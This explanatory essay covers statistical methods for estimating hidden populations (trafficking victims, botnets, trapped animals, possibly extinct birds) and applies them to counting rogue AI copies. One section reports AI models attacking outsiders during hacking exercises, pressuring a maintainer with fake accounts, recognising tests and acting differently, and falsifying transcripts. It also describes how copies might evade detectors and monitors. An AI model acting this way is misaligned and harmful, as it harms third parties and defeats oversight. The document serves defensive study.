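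To test how much this matters, Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets from a model in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. When they included all ten links, 94.4% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. With the stepwise procedure, only 39.1% did, and the average estimate was 12,193.

Whitehead and colleagues also objected to the assumption that only pairs of lists are linked, complaining that nobody can explain it to non-statisticians. A three-way link exists if, say, the connection between the police and NGO lists is stronger among people known to a local authority than among other people. The assumption might fail if a local authority deals with many children. Silverman notes that children, unlike adults, do not have to consent to a referral, so such an authority might pass more of its cases to both the police and NGOs.

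| Analysis of the same five lists | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six links between pairs, chosen stepwise (published estimate) | 11,313 | 9,918–13,046 |
| All ten links between pairs | 11,233 | 6,155–20,761 |
| Nine links between pairs and two three-way links | 5,552 | 4,407–7,485 |
| All links between pairs and all three-way links | 3,392 | 2,751–64,373 |

The third row comes from another standard procedure, which starts with all the links and removes those that contribute least. Its interval does not overlap with the published one. The last row required a small adjustment to combinations of lists that contained nobody. Only seven people are on three or more lists, so the data contain little information about three-way links and the interval in this row is very wide.

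Dutch estimates had a similar problem. Whitehead and colleagues cite an estimate of 17,812 victims in the Netherlands in 2014, with an interval of 14,026 to 23,874. A later analysis with a more detailed model gave 7,840 for the same year, with an interval of 7,040 to 8,450.

Silverman had also been re-examining his estimate. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019), he reported that a few of the models he could have chosen give quite different totals, and that another fitting method might have selected one of them. He developed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on the examples he tried. Whitehead and colleagues replied that the method still assumes with certainty that there are no three-way links, so no amount of data could overturn that assumption.

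Other users of the method defended it in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to the critics' reply, *Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), the defenders argued that the critics should have simulated data from a model without the four links that Silverman had left out. The critics answered that a sound method should work whatever the truth is. They also cited simulations by Silverman and two co-authors in which 61.4% of the uncorrected intervals contained the right answer, which is higher than 39.1% but still far below 95%. Silverman later gave an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 that allows for the choice of links.

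The correction for choosing links is therefore fairly modest, but it does not account for three-way links. If we assume there are none, a total of around 11,000 is still defensible, although the range of 10,000 to 13,000 was too narrow. Without that assumption, a total half as large would fit the data about as well. The model that gives 5,552 does better on one standard score that balances fit against complexity, and Silverman's does better on another.

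In March 2020 the UK's Office for National Statistics, quoted by Whitehead and colleagues, recommended against repeating multiple-systems estimation, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the model. Researchers who later reviewed the options for the UK wrote in Policing Insight that it was among the best methods available. They called for a new estimate, partly because more offences now count as modern slavery.

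Binette and Steorts compared several versions of the method on data from five studies. For the UK, one version gave an interval of 10,000 to 15,000 victims, which widened to 10,000 to 30,000 when they very slightly tightened the statistical test for including a link. The versions mostly agreed, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because every version tends to default to treating the lists as independent when there is very little overlap. In New Orleans, for example, only 12 people were on more than one list.

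They also tested the versions on parts of the data where the right answer is known. Anyone can do a crude check of this kind by hand. The police list has 1,169 people, of whom 68 were also on the NGO list, 81 on the government list and five on both. Someone who didn't know the length of the police list would estimate it as:

68 × 81 / 5 ≈ 1,100

That is very close, but the same calculation gives 405 people for the government list, which actually has 807. Both results depend on the same five people, so neither is strong evidence about the method.

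### Why more data would not settle it

Larger lists would narrow the intervals, but they would not show which model is right about the people on no list. In the example of the city, 170 people are on the police list only, 120 are on the charity's list only and 30 are on both. Let θ measure how strongly the lists are linked: the odds that someone known to the police is also on the charity's list, divided by the same odds for someone unknown to the police. The number on neither list is then:

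(170 × 120 / 30) × θ = 680θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 1,000. If θ is 3, the total is 2,360, and if θ is 0.5, it is 660. All three values of θ fit the observed counts perfectly, so the counts are not evidence for one over another.

Extra lists allow statisticians to estimate links between pairs of lists, but not every possible link. Five lists give 31 counts, while a model with every possible link has 32 unknowns. Statisticians usually set the link involving all the lists to zero. Binette and Steorts show that any method needs an assumption of this kind to estimate the number of people on no list from the observed counts, and that the data contain no information about whether the assumption is correct.

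William Link also pointed out in 2003 that when some members of a population are easier to catch than others, different assumptions about how catchability varies can predict the same data yet imply different population sizes. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, conclude that researchers should state their assumption, justify it from what they know about the lists, and examine how the estimate changes if it is wrong. They also conclude that researchers who can't justify any assumption should not publish an estimate.

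The problem is easiest to see with people who have no chance of being on any list. Suppose that, besides the victims Silverman's model describes, another 50,000 were locked in private houses and never met an official, a charity worker or a concerned neighbour. His table and the estimate of 11,313 would not change, even if there were 500,000 of these people.

Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims instead, since a rise or fall probably reflects a change in the total. That avoids the modelling, but it only works if the authorities keep finding the same share of victims. If a police force doubled its effort, for example, the number of known victims could rise even if slavery had not.

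### Phishing sites and Conficker

Security researchers have tried the same approach on the internet. In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) compared two sets of reports of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other organisations to steal passwords. Phishers vary their web addresses to get past filters, so Weaver and Collins grouped sites that behaved alike into scams. They also counted the blocks of 256 internet addresses from which the phishers operated.

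They estimated that in 80 days the reports had captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks. This may be partly because a block with several scams has several chances to appear in a report. A search for rogue AI might likewise find most of the affected networks but miss most of the instances.

*Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) explains why simple capture–recapture works badly for botnets. Machines join and leave, some are much easier to detect than others, and observers see addresses instead of machines. An address that 100 infected computers share is far more likely to appear in a sample than one that a single infected computer uses occasionally.

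She studied Conficker-C, a version of the Conficker worm that looked for other infected machines by contacting random addresses. A monitored network covering about 0.15% of the address space recorded 33.6 million addresses in 51 days. On a single day in April 2009, Kaspersky, a security company, saw only 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network, according to The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009).

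Weaver proposed modelling how one machine behaves instead of matching addresses. All the machines ran the same malicious code, and in a laboratory test an infected machine settled down to contacting about 2,400 addresses an hour. The monitored network should therefore receive this many contacts an hour from each active machine:

2,400 × 0.0015 = 3.6

If it received 360,000 in an hour, about 100,000 machines would be active. Like the early estimate of Mirai's size, this figure depends on the assumed scanning rate. If real machines made contact half as often as the one in the laboratory, the number would be 200,000. Investigators who captured a rogue AI could measure its activity in the same way, provided it behaved normally while they watched.

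### Possible lists of rogue AI hosts

Several organisations could keep lists of machines that host rogue AI. Cloud providers could record servers that were rented under a stolen identity and ran a model. GPU owners could report unauthorised work, and network operators could report machines that scanned for targets or sent unusually large files. Victims could list the addresses they were attacked from.

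These records would need a common unit, and a host is probably the most practical. An IP address with an exact time would identify a host better than a fingerprint of the weights, which is the same for every copy of a model. The cloud or internet provider can often trace the address and time to a particular customer or machine. The records of OpenAI's agents in 2026 had no reliable identifier of this kind, so nobody outside the company could match them.

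The lists would also need to be long enough to overlap. If 10,000 hosts existed and two organisations each independently found 1% of them, each list would contain 100 hosts, and the two lists would have one host in common on average. If each organisation found 10%, the lists would have 100 in common on average.

Alerts between organisations would be a bigger problem. Suppose there are 1,000 hosts, a cloud provider finds 200, a network operator finds 150, and 30 are on both lists, so the formula gives the right answer. The provider then sends its list to the operator, which checks the 170 hosts it had missed and confirms half of them. The operator's list grows to 235 and the overlap to 115:

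200 × 235 / 115 ≈ 409

The estimate has fallen by more than half, although nobody has removed any hosts. Defenders should still share alerts, because they need to stop the attacks. They could avoid this error by recording how they learned of each host and leaving out of their lists any they found only through someone else's alert. In this example, that would restore the estimate of 1,000.

Rapid clean-up would have the opposite effect, making the population seem larger than it is. If the provider shuts down its 200 hosts before the operator looks, the operator cannot find any of them, and the two lists will not overlap. A host that goes quiet after its first detection would cause the same error. Hosts may also disappear in groups, for example when a provider closes an account with 50 servers. Whitehead and colleagues raise this problem for families of trafficking victims, who tend to be found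 together. Treating the 50 servers as independent discoveries would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Near the end of a clean-up, every list might contain the same 20 hosts. The formula would then give an estimate of zero unseen hosts. The organisations may have found everything, or they may all have used the same detection rule or copied from each other. A set of weights on a disconnected drive would be on none of their lists. To have any chance of including it, investigators would need a different kind of list, such as one from physical inspections of stored drives.

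## Animals, malware and AI models that respond to being observed

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate the size of a population only if finding a member once doesn't change the chance of finding it again. Wildlife biologists have known for decades that this condition often fails for animals. Some avoid traps after their first capture (trap shyness), and others come back for the bait (trap happiness). Malware and AI models can also act differently when observed, sometimes before anyone has detected them.

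### Trap-shy and trap-happy animals

In a typical study, biologists set out a grid of perhaps 144 traps, mark each animal they catch, release it and trap again, often the next day. The simplest analysis assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch each time, whether or not it has been caught before. *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978) notes that most studies do not meet this assumption. It sets out eight models that let the chance of capture vary with time, between individuals, with earlier capture, or with any combination of these (summarised in Pollock, 2002).

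Trap shyness makes the two-sample estimate too high. In the earlier example, two searches found 200 and 150 members with 30 in common, which gave a total of 1,000. If shyness halved the overlap and the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would double:

200 × 150 / 15 = 2,000

In a trapping study the error would be slightly smaller, because the 15 animals missing from the overlap would also be missing from the second catch. The estimate would be 200 × 135 / 15 = 1,800. Trap-happy animals make the estimate too low. If twice as many marked animals returned, the overlap would be 60, the second catch 180 and the estimate 600.

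The model called M_b allows for this by giving animals one chance of capture before their first capture and another afterwards. Recaptures then show only how animals behave once someone has caught them, so the estimate of the total has to come from first captures. With N animals and a chance p of first capture, trappers should catch Np animals on the first day and N(1 − p)p new ones on the second. If they catch n1 = 200 and then n2 = 120 new ones, 1 − p is 120/200, p is 0.4 and N is 500. In general:

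N ≈ n1² / (n1 − n2) = 200² / (200 − 120) = 500

This is called a removal estimate because it works equally well if trappers remove the animals they catch. It would suit a clean-up of rogue AI, where defenders shut down the hosts they find and so cannot recapture them.

The removal estimate is fragile, though. Even if its assumptions hold, the 95% range around 500 is about 370 to 630, and there is no estimate if the second search catches as many new animals as the first. The method also requires both searches to be equally good. In the earlier example, the searches also found 200 members and then 120 new ones, but the true total was 1,000. The removal estimate is half that because the second search found only 15% of the remaining members instead of 20%, and in the formula, a smaller second catch implies that few are left.

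If the population replaces its losses, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose defenders remove 200 of 500 hosts and the population grows back from 300 to 400 before the next search. A search with the same 40% chance of finding each host then finds 160, and the estimate of the original population is 1,000.

More trapping days help, and Otis and colleagues recommend at least five, but no number of days solves every problem. They warn that an animal that becomes impossible to catch looks the same in the data as one that has died or left. Similarly, a rogue host that goes quiet after an alert could look like one that somebody has cleaned.

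### Members that nobody catches even once

An overestimate wastes effort, but an underestimate could lead defenders to stop searching while rogue AIs are still running. Underestimates happen when some copies avoid every detector from the start, as Mirai could have avoided the researchers' telescope. If 400 of 1,000 copies never appear in any search, and each search finds 20% of the others, two searches will find 120 copies each and have 24 in common. The estimate will be 600, and more searches of the same kind would make it look more precise without bringing it closer to 1,000.

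Estimates are also too low when members of a population learn from each other's capture. M_b assumes that an animal changes its behaviour only after its own capture, which is reasonable for mice, but copies of an AI system could exchange information. OpenAI's agents left each other messages, and in Zhou and Freeman's experiments notes from earlier copies helped later ones. If copies shared news of a detection, those not yet found could also become harder to find.

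In the table, defenders search a population four times and remove everything they find. The catches fit both a population of 500 whose members learn nothing and a population of 1,000 whose survivors become harder to find with each search.

| Search | New copies found | Chance of finding each copy, if there were 500 | Chance of finding each copy, if there were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40% | 20% |
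| 2 | 120 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 72 | 40% | 11% |
| 4 | 43 | 40% | 7% |
| Copies left | | 65 | 565 |

The removal estimate is 500 in both cases. Defenders would catch fewer and fewer copies and might conclude that the clean-up was nearly finished when more than half of the copies were still running.

The two-sample estimate works better with some kinds of shared learning. If every copy, detected or not, became equally hard to find, a second search might find 10 of the 200 known copies and 40 of the other 800, and the estimate would still be 1,000. But this requires defenders to leave detected copies running. The estimate also fails if only some of the copies learn to hide. If half of the 800 became undetectable and nothing else changed, a second search with a 20% chance of finding each remaining copy would find 40 known copies and 80 new ones, giving an estimate of 600 instead of 1,000.

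Copies would not even need to communicate, since copies of one model are likely to react to a detector in the same way.

### Malware under analysis

Security analysts study malware by running it in a sandbox and recording what it does. Many malicious programs check for signs of analysis, and some then stop, wait or do something harmless. For *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran more than 180,000 Windows samples with a tool that recognises and counteracts 53 such techniques so that the program keeps running. The share of malware that used at least one of these techniques rose from about 30% in 2016 to over 40% in 2020. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites measurements between 40% and 80%.

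These figures depend on what counts as evasion. Maffia and colleagues found that legitimate software often uses four of the techniques for innocent reasons. For example, a program might check how many processors a computer has so that it can divide up its work. But a tool that recognises only documented techniques will miss new ones. The figures also count every sample in which a technique was found, whether or not the sample would have behaved differently without it.

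Malware that avoids analysis can also miss real targets. Malware has become less likely to check whether it is on a virtual machine, probably because companies now run so many of their real servers on them. A rogue AI that avoided every machine resembling a decoy might similarly have to pass up many useful hosts.

To find out whether a malware sample changes its behaviour, analysts run it in several environments, including ordinary physical computers, and compare the results. They also make their sandboxes look more like computers that people use, as *MLRan* (2025) describes for ransomware. A third approach is to record what malware does on users' own computers. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues used records that an antivirus company had collected in 2018 from 5.4 million computers whose owners had run the programs themselves.

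The number of actions a malicious program took varied six times as much between computers as it did for harmless programs. Evasion explains only part of this variation. The worm Ramnit, for example, took certain actions only on a vulnerable version of Windows because it didn't need them elsewhere. Despite this variation, file names collected from three computers were enough, on average, to match 90% of a malware sample's runs.

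Detectors developed in a sandbox can look better than they are. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* reports that a detector trained on sandbox recordings did 7% better on evasive families of malware than on other families when tested in the sandbox, but 3% worse on evasive families than on others when tested on real computers. Evasive malware tends to stop early in a sandbox, so the detector may have learned to treat short recordings as suspicious.

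A rogue AI that behaves differently when observed could distort a count in either direction. Weaver's method, which relies on the traffic of one captured specimen, would give an estimate ten times too high if the captured AI sent traffic at a tenth of its normal rate. If it sent no recognisable traffic, investigators would have no fingerprint to look for and might miss every other host.

### AI models that suspect a test

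In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

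Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises of this kind in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
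| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. They also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 runs means a true rate of at most about 1%, but only in situations that the model interprets in the same way.

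There is some evidence for both explanations. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly gave good reasons for holding back, such as that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested. After an earlier test of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI also warned that sophisticated models might act only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

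Suspecting that a situation is artificial does not always make a model more careful. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attempted an attack in 32% of runs. In the original incident, Mythos 5 mistook a real maintainer for a simulated one. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that case with 16 added pieces of evidence that he was real and unconnected to the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Investigators questioning a captured rogue AI could not safely assume that other copies would act as it said they would.

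In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them directly which was which. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest release did best. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than any model in AISI's table, so current models may well do better.

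Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. Researchers who can see a model's internal activity do not have to rely on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use the internal activity of all six models studied to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that recognising tests involves several distinct abilities. A model that can spot a benchmark question might therefore be poor at spotting a decoy server.

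None of these experiments measured whether an AI would hide from a census. A copy running on a stranger's server is rogue even if it behaves perfectly, so it still has to be counted, and a network telescope gives it no sign that it is being observed. The results matter most for decoy machines, which record an AI only if it tries to break in. If newer models treated decoys as they treated AISI's exercises, a count based on decoys could fall almost to zero even if the number of rogue AIs stayed the same.

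It is also unclear how often models conceal what they have done. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence in four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts.

### Making a count less sensitive to observation

Records that organisations keep anyway are probably the best protection, because collecting them doesn't require staging a situation that an AI might recognise. AISI discovered the July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Records of what an AI did are safer to rely on than records of its reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of Mythos 5's other break-ins because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

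Investigators still have to search the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about coverage but says less about sensitivity. A scan that detected only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time:

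0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

Using several kinds of detector helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent detectors that each find 80% of copies will together miss only 4%. But if 10% of copies are invisible to both, they will miss at least 10%. Comparing the detectors' counts can also reveal evasion, much as comparing malware's behaviour in a sandbox and on a physical computer does. If decoys recorded fewer attacks each month while network operators saw no decline, the AIs might be avoiding the decoys.

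Unannounced searches give copies less opportunity to prepare, and choosing machines and times at random makes the next search hard to predict. Several organisations could also search at the same moment and compare their lists only afterwards. A detection by one organisation could not then change what the others found, and the population would have little time to grow or shrink between searches. But defenders would have to wait until every search had finished before shutting anything down, so simultaneous searching works better for short searches than long ones.

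Defenders could measure detection probability directly by planting harmless test copies on some machines without telling the searchers which ones. Suppose the searchers find 40 of 50 planted copies, or 80%, along with 120 rogue ones. The estimated number of rogue copies is:

120 / 0.8 = 150

With only 50 planted copies, the true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%, so the estimate ranges from roughly 135 to 180. The method is also useful when searchers find no rogue copies. If they find all 50 planted ones, the detection rate is probably at least 94%, so they would be unlikely to miss a rogue copy that was equally easy to find.

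Rogue copies might be much harder to find than planted ones. If they were half as likely to be detected, the 120 discoveries would imply 300 rogue copies instead of 150. A separate team could make some of the planted copies as hard to find as possible, and the searchers could base their estimate on the detection rate for those. The estimate would still depend on how well the team had guessed the ways a rogue AI might hide.

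## The ivory-billed woodpecker: inferring extinction from sightings

Ornithologists can't release ivory-billed woodpeckers to measure how many they find, the way searchers can plant test copies of an AI model. Often their only evidence about a missing bird is a list of the dates on which people saw it. Statisticians have developed tests that use such a list to judge whether a species is extinct. For the ivory-bill, the same test can give an extinction date of 1940 or 2080, depending on which sightings the statistician accepts.

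### Eighty years of disputed sightings

The ivory-bill was the largest woodpecker in the United States. Loggers cleared most of the swamp forest where it lived, and collectors shot many of the birds that were left. In the late 1930s the ornithologist James Tanner estimated that 22 to 24 remained. The last commonly accepted sighting was in April 1944 in the Singer Tract, a forest in Louisiana, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes Delisting 23 Species*.

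People have reported ivory-bills ever since, but the similar-looking pileated woodpecker still lives in the same forests. In 2004, reports from a wildlife refuge in Arkansas led to a search by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and to four seconds of blurred video, in which a large woodpecker flies from a tree. John Fitzpatrick and colleagues announced in *Science* in 2005 that the ivory-bill had survived. David Sibley and colleagues replied that the bird in the video was probably a normal pileated woodpecker. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the federal list of endangered species, agreed with Fitzpatrick's team. Further searches of the refuge in 2006 and 2007 found no more evidence.

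Later claims have followed the same pattern. Researchers in Florida recorded knocks and calls in 2005 and 2006, but the state's bird records committee did not accept them. In 2023 another team published trail-camera photographs and drone videos from Louisiana but did not claim they were conclusive. In *How do scientists decide a species has gone extinct*, Carstens describes an October 2021 sighting by Mark Michaels, a self-taught ornithologist, who thought the bird was a duck until he noticed it tucking in its wings as it flew. Chris Elphick, a conservation biologist, finds it inconceivable that people could have searched for hundreds of thousands of hours without getting a good picture if a population existed. He assumes that each hour of searching has more than a tiny chance of detecting the bird, which is reasonable for a large, noisy species.

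In September 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which had accepted the Arkansas video, proposed to declare the ivory-bill and 22 other species extinct. The proposal followed a review the agency completed in 2019, according to the Arkansas radio station KUAF (2023). In July 2022 it gave itself six more months to decide and asked for more comments (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Service Announces 6-Month Extension on Final Decision for the Ivory-billed Woodpecker*, 2022). In October 2023 it removed 21 of the species from the endangered species list but left the woodpecker for a separate decision (Defenders of Wildlife, *Majority Hadn’t Been Seen Prior to Their Listing*).

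It had not made that decision by December 2026, so the bird is still officially endangered in the United States. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the global list of threatened species, calls it critically endangered and possibly extinct. NatureServe, an American conservation organisation, calls it "presumed extinct".

### How long a silence has to last

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a simple test, which Smith and Solow, in *Missing and presumed lost*, later explained using a seal. Suppose people watch for a species over a period of length T and see it n times, the last time at t. If the species is still alive and people see it at a steady average rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. Each then has a chance of t/T of falling before t, and if the sightings are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

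p = (t/T)^n

For ten sightings in the first half of a century and none in the second, this gives:

(50/100)^10 ≈ 0.001

So a living species would produce a record like this about once in a thousand times. (This isn't the probability that the species is alive, which would again require Bayes' rule and a prior.)

The more often people used to see the species, the shorter the gap in sightings needs to be to suggest extinction. If they saw it 20 times in 20 weeks, just over three more weeks without a sighting would bring p below 0.05, the conventional threshold. If they saw it only four times in those 20 weeks, it would take about 22 more weeks.

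People saw the Caribbean monk seal in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Smith and Solow start the clock at the first sighting, which leaves four, and end it in 2011:

(37/96)^4 ≈ 0.022

By the usual standard, the seal is extinct. But the test assumes a steady sighting rate, and Smith and Solow point out that the rate depends on both how many animals there are and how much people look. A dying species usually becomes rarer first. In the example of ten sightings in a century, suppose that the sighting rate halves every decade while the species survives. Nearly all the sightings would then fall in the first 50 years anyway:

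[(1 − 0.5^5) / (1 − 0.5^10)]^10 ≈ 0.74

The same 50-year silence, which seemed almost impossible for a living species, is now what we would expect.

In practice nobody knows how fast the rate fell. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) gives a second test, which estimates the decline from how early the sightings fall on average, then calculates how unlikely the final gap would be if the species still survived. For the monk seal, this raises p from 0.022 to 0.17, which is no longer significant. However, Smith and Solow see no sign in the record that sightings were declining before 1952.

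The difference is much larger for the black-footed ferret in Wyoming. Its record has 28 sightings between 1972 and 1984, then none through the end of 1990. The steady-rate formula gives a p of about 0.00001, while Solow's test for a declining population gives 0.05.

Allowing for a decline also makes real extinctions harder to detect. Solow simulated records of 20 sightings in which the species died out halfway through the period. The test detected 85% of extinctions when the sighting rate had fallen by 39% beforehand, but only 32% when it had fallen by 86%. As Solow notes, it is paradoxically easier to show that a common species has died out than a rare one.

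Sightings become rarer when people search less, just as they do when a population shrinks. Collectors may lose interest, or a forest may become hard to reach, while the animals are still there. Some species are so hard to find that even a very long gap in sightings is weak evidence of extinction. The coelacanth, a deep-water fish, was not recorded alive until 1938.

### The dodo's thinning record

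The dodo's last ten confirmed sightings were in 1598, 1601, 1602, 1607, 1611, 1628 (twice), 1631, 1638 and 1662. The last gap was the longest, at 24 years, which suggests that the bird was getting rarer and could have survived unseen for some time after 1662.

In 2003 David Roberts and Andrew Solow estimated when the dodo died out without assuming a steady rate of sightings or any particular kind of decline. They used a mathematical result showing that the dates of the last few events in a long series that ends follow roughly the same statistical pattern, whatever the rest of the series looked like. Their method estimates the pattern's shape from the gaps between the last sightings, then estimates the extinction date as a weighted sum of the sighting dates. Longer gaps between the last sightings put the estimate further past the final sighting and widen its interval. For the dodo, the method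 gave 1690, with a 95% interval from 1669 to 1797.

The steady-rate test, applied to the same ten sightings and counting time from 1598, gives a p-value that falls below 0.05 in 1687, more than a century before the end of Roberts and Solow's interval.

Historians then found records that seemed to confirm the later date. National Geographic's *The Dodo is Dead, Long Live the Dodo* reports that hunters killed dodos for the governor of Mauritius in 1673, and that his successor mentioned live dodos at least twelve times between 1685 and 1688. If he was right, anyone using the steady-rate test would have declared the dodo extinct a year before somebody caught one.

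But the birds may not have been dodos. The ornithologist Anthony Cheke, quoted in Live Science's *Dodo Tales*, argues that the dodo had disappeared from the main island by the 1660s and that people had begun calling another flightless bird, the red rail, by the same name. This makes the estimate of 1690 less well confirmed than it looks.

### Which woodpecker sightings count

Most analyses of the ivory-bill use a list of 68 sightings from 1897 onwards. The list classes each one as supported by physical evidence (such as a specimen or an undisputed photograph), accepted by independent experts, or controversial.

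Even a single disputed sighting can decide the result. Suppose that 39 sightings are certain, that the last of them was in 1944, and that the observation period runs from 1897 to 2009. The steady-rate formula then gives a p of less than one in a hundred trillion. If the statistician also accepts the Arkansas sighting of 2004, the formula gives:

(107/112)^40 ≈ 0.16

That is no evidence of extinction by the usual standard, and the whole difference comes from one blurred video.

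Solow, Smith and colleagues tried to avoid this all-or-nothing choice in *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker* (2012). They treated 39 sightings as certain and 29 as uncertain, and assumed that mistaken reports arrive at their own steady rate whether or not the species is alive. Extinction then stops the real sightings but not the mistakes, so the total should fall. Their record was about four times as likely if the bird was extinct as if it was alive (a Bayes factor of 4.03). Someone who started at even odds would become 80% sure of extinction, much less sure than the formula implies when applied only to the certain sightings. The most likely extinction dates cluster around 1944, 1952 and 1988.

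Two years later, Solow and Beet (2014), *On uncertain sightings and inference about extinction*, noted that every uncertain sighting in the record came after the last certain one, which they thought was an artefact. A plausible explanation is that nobody had much reason to question a report of an ivory-bill in 1910, when everyone knew the species existed. When Solow and Beet allowed the two kinds of sighting to overlap in time, their conclusion about extinction depended on whether they assumed that genuine sightings of both kinds came from one process or from two separate ones, and the dates alone can't show which assumption is right.

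In *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues (2020) were stricter and counted only sightings with physical evidence as certain. The last such sighting was in 1939.

| Analysis | Sightings treated as certain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solow and colleagues | 39, with 29 uncertain | Extinction favoured about 4 to 1 |
| Kodikara and colleagues | Physical evidence only, others left out | Extinct by 1940 (95% interval 1940–1944) |
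| Kodikara and colleagues | Physical evidence only, others uncertain | Extinct by 1940 (95% interval 1940–1945) |
| Kodikara and colleagues | All 68 | Extinct in 2080, so probably still alive |

The narrow intervals in the second and third rows are hard to believe, because the most likely extinction date is four years before a sighting that ornithologists generally accept. The intervals are narrow because the model assumes a steady sighting rate. It estimates that a living population produced physical evidence in about half of all years, so five years in a row without any would happen only about 3% of the time. But much of the early evidence was dead birds. Once few birds were left and fewer people were shooting them, five years could easily have passed without a new specimen even if the species was still alive.

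Gotelli and colleagues, also writing in 2012, left out the disputed sightings and used the dates of museum specimens. They concluded that there was practically no chance that the bird survived. Their method similarly depends on people continuing to collect, since a museum stops receiving specimens when people stop supplying them. They also proposed a rule for when to stop searching, based on the other birds that searchers see. Once searchers have seen every species on their list at least twice, they are unlikely to add a new one by continuing. The rule uses information about search effort that a list of dates lacks, but searchers who follow it could still miss a bird much shyer than the others.

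Physical evidence isn't always decisive either. In the late 1960s two observers in Florida collected a feather from a tree where they had reported seeing ivory-bills. An expert identified it as an ivory-bill's, and it looked fresh, but nobody could establish its age.

### When the verdict is wrong

*When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have wrongly presumed more than 100 vertebrate species extinct. The same mistake happens with invertebrates. In 2007, a researcher announced that the Aldabra banded snail was extinct because nobody had found one since 1997, despite thorough searches in 2005 and 2006. The snail was found again in 2014.

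In a 2011 study of missing mammals, Fisher and Blomberg found that species threatened by habitat loss were more likely to be rediscovered than those threatened by introduced predators or disease. This makes sense because clearing a forest can leave a few patches where some animals survive, while a disease can spread to every patch. Similarly, shutting down rogue AI on the known hosts might leave small groups elsewhere, whereas a security update that reached every vulnerable device would be harder to survive.

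Statistical tests don't remove the risk. Roberts and Jarić (2016), in *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds*, estimated extinction dates for 41 kinds of bird, all before 2009. But for 14 of them, the 95% interval extended past the end of the observation period, so they might still be alive.

The great auk, a flightless seabird, is a useful check on these methods because everyone agrees that it is extinct. Hunters killed the last confirmed bird in Iceland in 1844. Snyderman and colleagues estimated an extinction date of 1848 from specimens and confirmed sightings, and 1860 when they included unconfirmed sightings. Both dates are plausible, but a model based on radiocarbon dates of remains gave 2037, or 1416 when restricted to the best of those dates.

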